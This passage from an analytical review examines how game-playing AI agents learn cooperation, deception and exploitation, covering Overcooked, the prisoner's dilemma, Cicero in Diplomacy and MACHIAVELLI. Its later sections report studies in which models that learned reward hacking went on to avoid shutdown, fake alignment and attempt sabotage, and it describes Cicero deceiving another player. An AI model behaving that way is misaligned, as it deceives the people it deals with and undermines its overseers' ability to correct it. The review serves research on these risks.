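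The method that combined programs with human games scored highest in both kitchens, but by less than Liang and colleagues claim. They report improvements of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods. By their own scores, its lead over the best earlier method is about 20% in Counter Circuit (91.1 against 76.2) and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter (93.1 against 85.3), and the 9% lead is not statistically significant.

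GAMMA also can't make up for behavior missing from its data. One pool of programs, built so that its members' strategies would clash, included none that cooked with tomatoes. An agent that trained with this pool scored 27.1 in the tomato kitchen, and GAMMA raised that score only to 34.7.

In both kitchens, the agent trained with a human clone beat fictitious co-play, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. The amount of data may explain much of this. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and used only half to build the training partner. Liang and colleagues had 15 games of similar length for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for the tomato kitchen, though they kept some back for testing. Their version of fictitious co-play also used 24 partners instead of 96. Human data is probably more useful in the tomato kitchen too, because there are several sensible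 ways to work there. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so this is only a plausible explanation.

A team can score well even when the agent is a bad partner, because the person may do all the work. Liang and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the agents as well. People liked agents that adapted to them. One participant began leaving spare onions on the counter to save time and noticed the agent doing the same. About half of the participants described themselves as novices at the game, and their scores improved with practice, so the people were adapting too.

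Recordings of people can evidently help an agent coordinate with them, especially when a task has more than one reasonable solution. But no agent in these kitchens gave anything up for its partner, because both cooks got the points for every soup.

### When helping costs something

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game in which cooperation has a price. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. These are typical payoffs to the player making the choice:

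| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate (3 points each) than if they both defect (1 point each). If the game is repeated, a player has a selfish reason to cooperate, because the partner can respond in later rounds. Taking turns exploiting each other earns the pair 5 points a round, less than the 6 they earn by both cooperating.

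Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, gathered 168,386 decisions from earlier experiments in which people played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. They took 8,257 sequences with enough recorded history, trained several kinds of learning program on 8,000 of them, and tested the programs on the other 257. During this training, a program's reward depended on whether its choice matched the person's, not on the points in the game.

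People's cooperation fell slowly over the rounds, from about 70% to about 40%. Two bandits, simple programs that track how well each action has done and ignore the situation, reproduced the decline. Programs that also used the current situation mostly settled on a fixed rate of cooperation. The reinforcement learners, which also account for later consequences, appeared to defect whatever happened.

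The reinforcement learning programs earned reward for matching people. If cooperation fell steadily from 70% to 40%, people cooperated in about 55% of rounds, so a program that always cooperated would have matched them about 55% of the time, and one that always defected only about 45%. The programs therefore seem to have failed at copying people, and their defection is little evidence that reinforcement learning makes programs selfish or of what selfish programs would do.

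The bandits' success is also less impressive than it sounds, because two other programs had low prediction errors without learning anything. They chose at random, and 50% is close to the human average. Lin and colleagues warn about this, and they also suggest that people may ignore the situation when they play, since bandits fit the data best. But average cooperation can't establish this. If most players copy their partner's last move and a few defect, the defections spread and the average falls, even though nearly everyone is paying close attention to the situation.

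Lin and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs. The paper lists payoffs of 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for exploiting a cooperator, which contradicts its own definition of the game. The two numbers were probably swapped by mistake. But if the software used them as printed, the programs that learned to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator were just taking the most profitable option.

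A system that copied these players accurately would cooperate about as often as they did and give up about as quickly. It would be a good model of people playing for money, but few people would want an AI to treat them that way.

### Cicero and honesty in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. They don't have to keep their promises, and breaking one at the right moment is a normal way to win. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a Meta program that played the game and negotiated in plain English.

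Cicero learned from games on webDiplomacy.net, including the messages players sent each other. These messages could contain personal details or private conversations, a privacy problem that Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

The players' messages also contained lies. A language model trained to imitate them would learn to produce lies, so Meta's team tied what Cicero wrote to what it planned to do. One part of the program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the planned moves. Cicero was supposed to offer support only if it was planning, at that moment, to give it.

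Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. According to *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, a forum summary, the other players took it for a person, and it was apparently more honest than most of them. The summary quotes Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion and co-author of the Cicero paper, who called Cicero "ruthless" but said its messages had some empathy.

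*AI Deception*, a 2024 survey by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, disputes the claim that Cicero was honest. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models could only play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. That is a reasonable answer to fears about Cicero itself, but it doesn't address whether Cicero was honest.

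The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. Cicero revised its plans during the game, so a promise could match its plan when sent but no longer match it a turn later. Nothing in the method made Cicero keep its promises. A person who made sincere promises but broke them whenever a better move appeared would not have a reputation for honesty. The England example is harder to excuse, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it offered protection.

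Whatever honesty Cicero had came from a restriction its designers added. Cicero learned how to negotiate from human games, and good Diplomacy players negotiate partly by deceiving each other.

### Points for betrayal

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a test of how agents behave when they learn from a game's points alone. It consists of 134 text adventures, with more than half a million scenes in all, in which the player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. A language model labelled the scenes for harms such as deception, injury to others and the pursuit of power, so the researchers could measure how much harm an agent did while pursuing a high score.

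The researchers found some tension between scoring well and behaving well. Agents trained to earn points tended to do more harm than language models that played without such training. Harm fell when the researchers instructed a language model to act morally, or when they gave a reinforcement learner an "artificial conscience" that made it less likely to choose actions a language model classified as wrong. Both methods usually lowered scores too, though some agents did better than others on both score and conduct.

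These agents did not learn from recordings of players, so the results don't show what copying people would do. Their behavior did depend heavily on what the game's author chose to reward. If a story awards an achievement for poisoning the king, an agent that learns from achievements will learn to poison him, and a human player who wants the same achievement will leave a recording of the poisoning.

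### Rewarding an agent for its partner's gain

A designer who wants a prosocial agent can write concern for others into the reward and do without human play. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the reward

U = (1 − w) × own points + w × partner's points

With w = 0 the agent is selfish, and with w = 1/2 it counts both players' points equally.

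They tested this in the Stag Hunt. Two players who hunt together get 2 points each. A player who forages for mushrooms gets 1 point whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone gets gored by the stag. Both players do best if both hunt, but a player who doesn't trust the other to hunt will forage.

Suppose being gored costs 2 points, and let p be the chance that the partner hunts. A selfish agent hunts if

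2p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 1

so it needs to be at least 75% sure of its partner. For an agent with w = 1/2, a hunt by one player alone is worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, whichever of them gets gored. It hunts if

2p − 0.5(1 − p) ≥ −0.5p + (1 − p)

which is true once p reaches 37.5%. The required confidence halves because the agent now also counts the harm to a partner it leaves to hunt alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that a high enough w in either player makes joint hunting the only stable result of learning in such games. In their experiments with this simple two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In more complex two-player games on a small grid, a single prosocial agent could help when the players had to wait for plants to ripen, but it made little difference in a version of the Stag Hunt where the stag chased the nearest player. With five players,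 a prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network helped a great deal, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other. In a game where the player who worked least determined everyone's result, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

The Stag Hunt is a favourable case because concern for the partner also benefits the agent, which it may not do in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the earlier table and w = 1/2, cooperating with a defector is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 to the agent, and defecting back is worth 1. The agent therefore keeps cooperating and gets 0 points a round while its partner gets 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that partners can exploit such an agent, and for such games they suggest strategies that cooperate only under certain conditions.

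### Which agents people choose

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested how people respond to agents with this kind of reward. In its game, Coins, two players of different colours walk around a room picking up coins. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour.

Agents trained only on their own points took every coin they could. If half the coins they take are their partner's colour, each coin brings the pair an average of 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 points, and pairs of selfish agents did score about zero. Agents trained to value both players' points equally learned to leave their partner's coins alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions.

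Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents. They rated the prosocial ones as much warmer and preferred them. In the third study, people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by about 2.1. People's impressions of an agent predicted their choices better than their score with it did. In the first two studies, after the researchers controlled for warmth, people liked an agent slightly less the more competent it seemed.

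Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial agents. One person disliked a selfish agent so much that they wanted to download its code and erase it.

Partner choice is a good test because people lose something if they choose badly, and nobody has to define prosocial behaviour in advance. But it measures only how the agent treats the person choosing. In a game with three players, two could be good partners to each other by exploiting the third. McKee and colleagues say that measuring preferences doesn't solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. An agent trained to be chosen could also learn to seem warm without being any more considerate, which would be reward hacking.

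### Cooperation through mutual pressure

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) got agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without human data. They trained each agent to maximise only its own points over games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with fixed strategies. Five probabilities defined each program: its chance of cooperating in the first round, and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

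The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when the team removed the fixed programs or told them at the start who their partner was. Variety among the partners mattered because it forced an agent to work out during each game whom it was facing and adjust its play.

Weis and colleagues traced the process in separate experiments:

1. An agent trained against the fixed programs learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and switch to the most profitable reply.
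2. A second agent, trained against this one, learned to extort it. It behaved in such a way that the first agent did best by cooperating, while the second kept the larger share of the points.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating more.

This route to cooperation is selfish, so it works only when partners retaliate against defection. If a partner cooperates no matter what, the most profitable reply is to defect every round, and these agents learned to find the most profitable reply to fixed strategies. We should therefore expect them to treat equals well and exploit anyone who can't retaliate. People who worry about how very capable AI systems will treat humans are mostly worried about situations where humans can't retaliate.

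The agent with w = 1/2 has the opposite weakness. It treats an unconditional cooperator well but keeps treating an exploiter well too. A copy of human players would presumably fall in between, since many people cooperate with those who cooperate and stop when others take advantage of them. That is a point in favour of human data, although the falling cooperation in Lin and colleagues' records shows how easily such people can lead each other to cooperate less.

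### Conduct outside the game

Most of the agents in these experiments can do little outside their games, so there is little behavior elsewhere to examine. A policy trained on *Overcooked* can choose among six actions in a few kitchens, and Cicero could negotiate only about Diplomacy. Language models are different, because after training on a game they can still answer questions, write code or give advice.

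In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards that expressed a moral principle. One version penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and another rewarded it for the two players' total points. Some of the strategies it learned carried over to other simple games with different payoffs. But those games were much like the first one, and a model that cooperates in them could still behave badly elsewhere, for example by lying to a customer.

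There is more evidence that bad conduct can spread. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models on over a thousand examples of exploiting flaws in the grading of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then misbehaved in unrelated ways. It wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers regard this evidence as preliminary because the models learned from written examples of cheating instead of discovering it themselves.

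*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, more realistic experiment at Anthropic. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks.

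The remedy most relevant to games was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. What a model learns from an act therefore seems to depend partly on how the training presents it. The rules of Diplomacy allow bluffing, and all the players have agreed to them. A model trained on records of these bluffs might learn that people bluff in Diplomacy, or it might learn to deceive people whenever that is useful. Telling the model the rules could make the first outcome more likely, but this is a guess, because the experiment used programming tasks.

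None of the experiments described here trained a system on recordings of people playing a game and then measured how it treated people outside games. The studies with human recordings measured behavior only within the game, and the studies that looked further used written examples of cheating, programming tasks or payoff tables. These experiments give some reason to worry about agents that learn to exploit a score, but very little reason to expect that an agent that has learned to share with a stranger in a game will be considerate in other situations.
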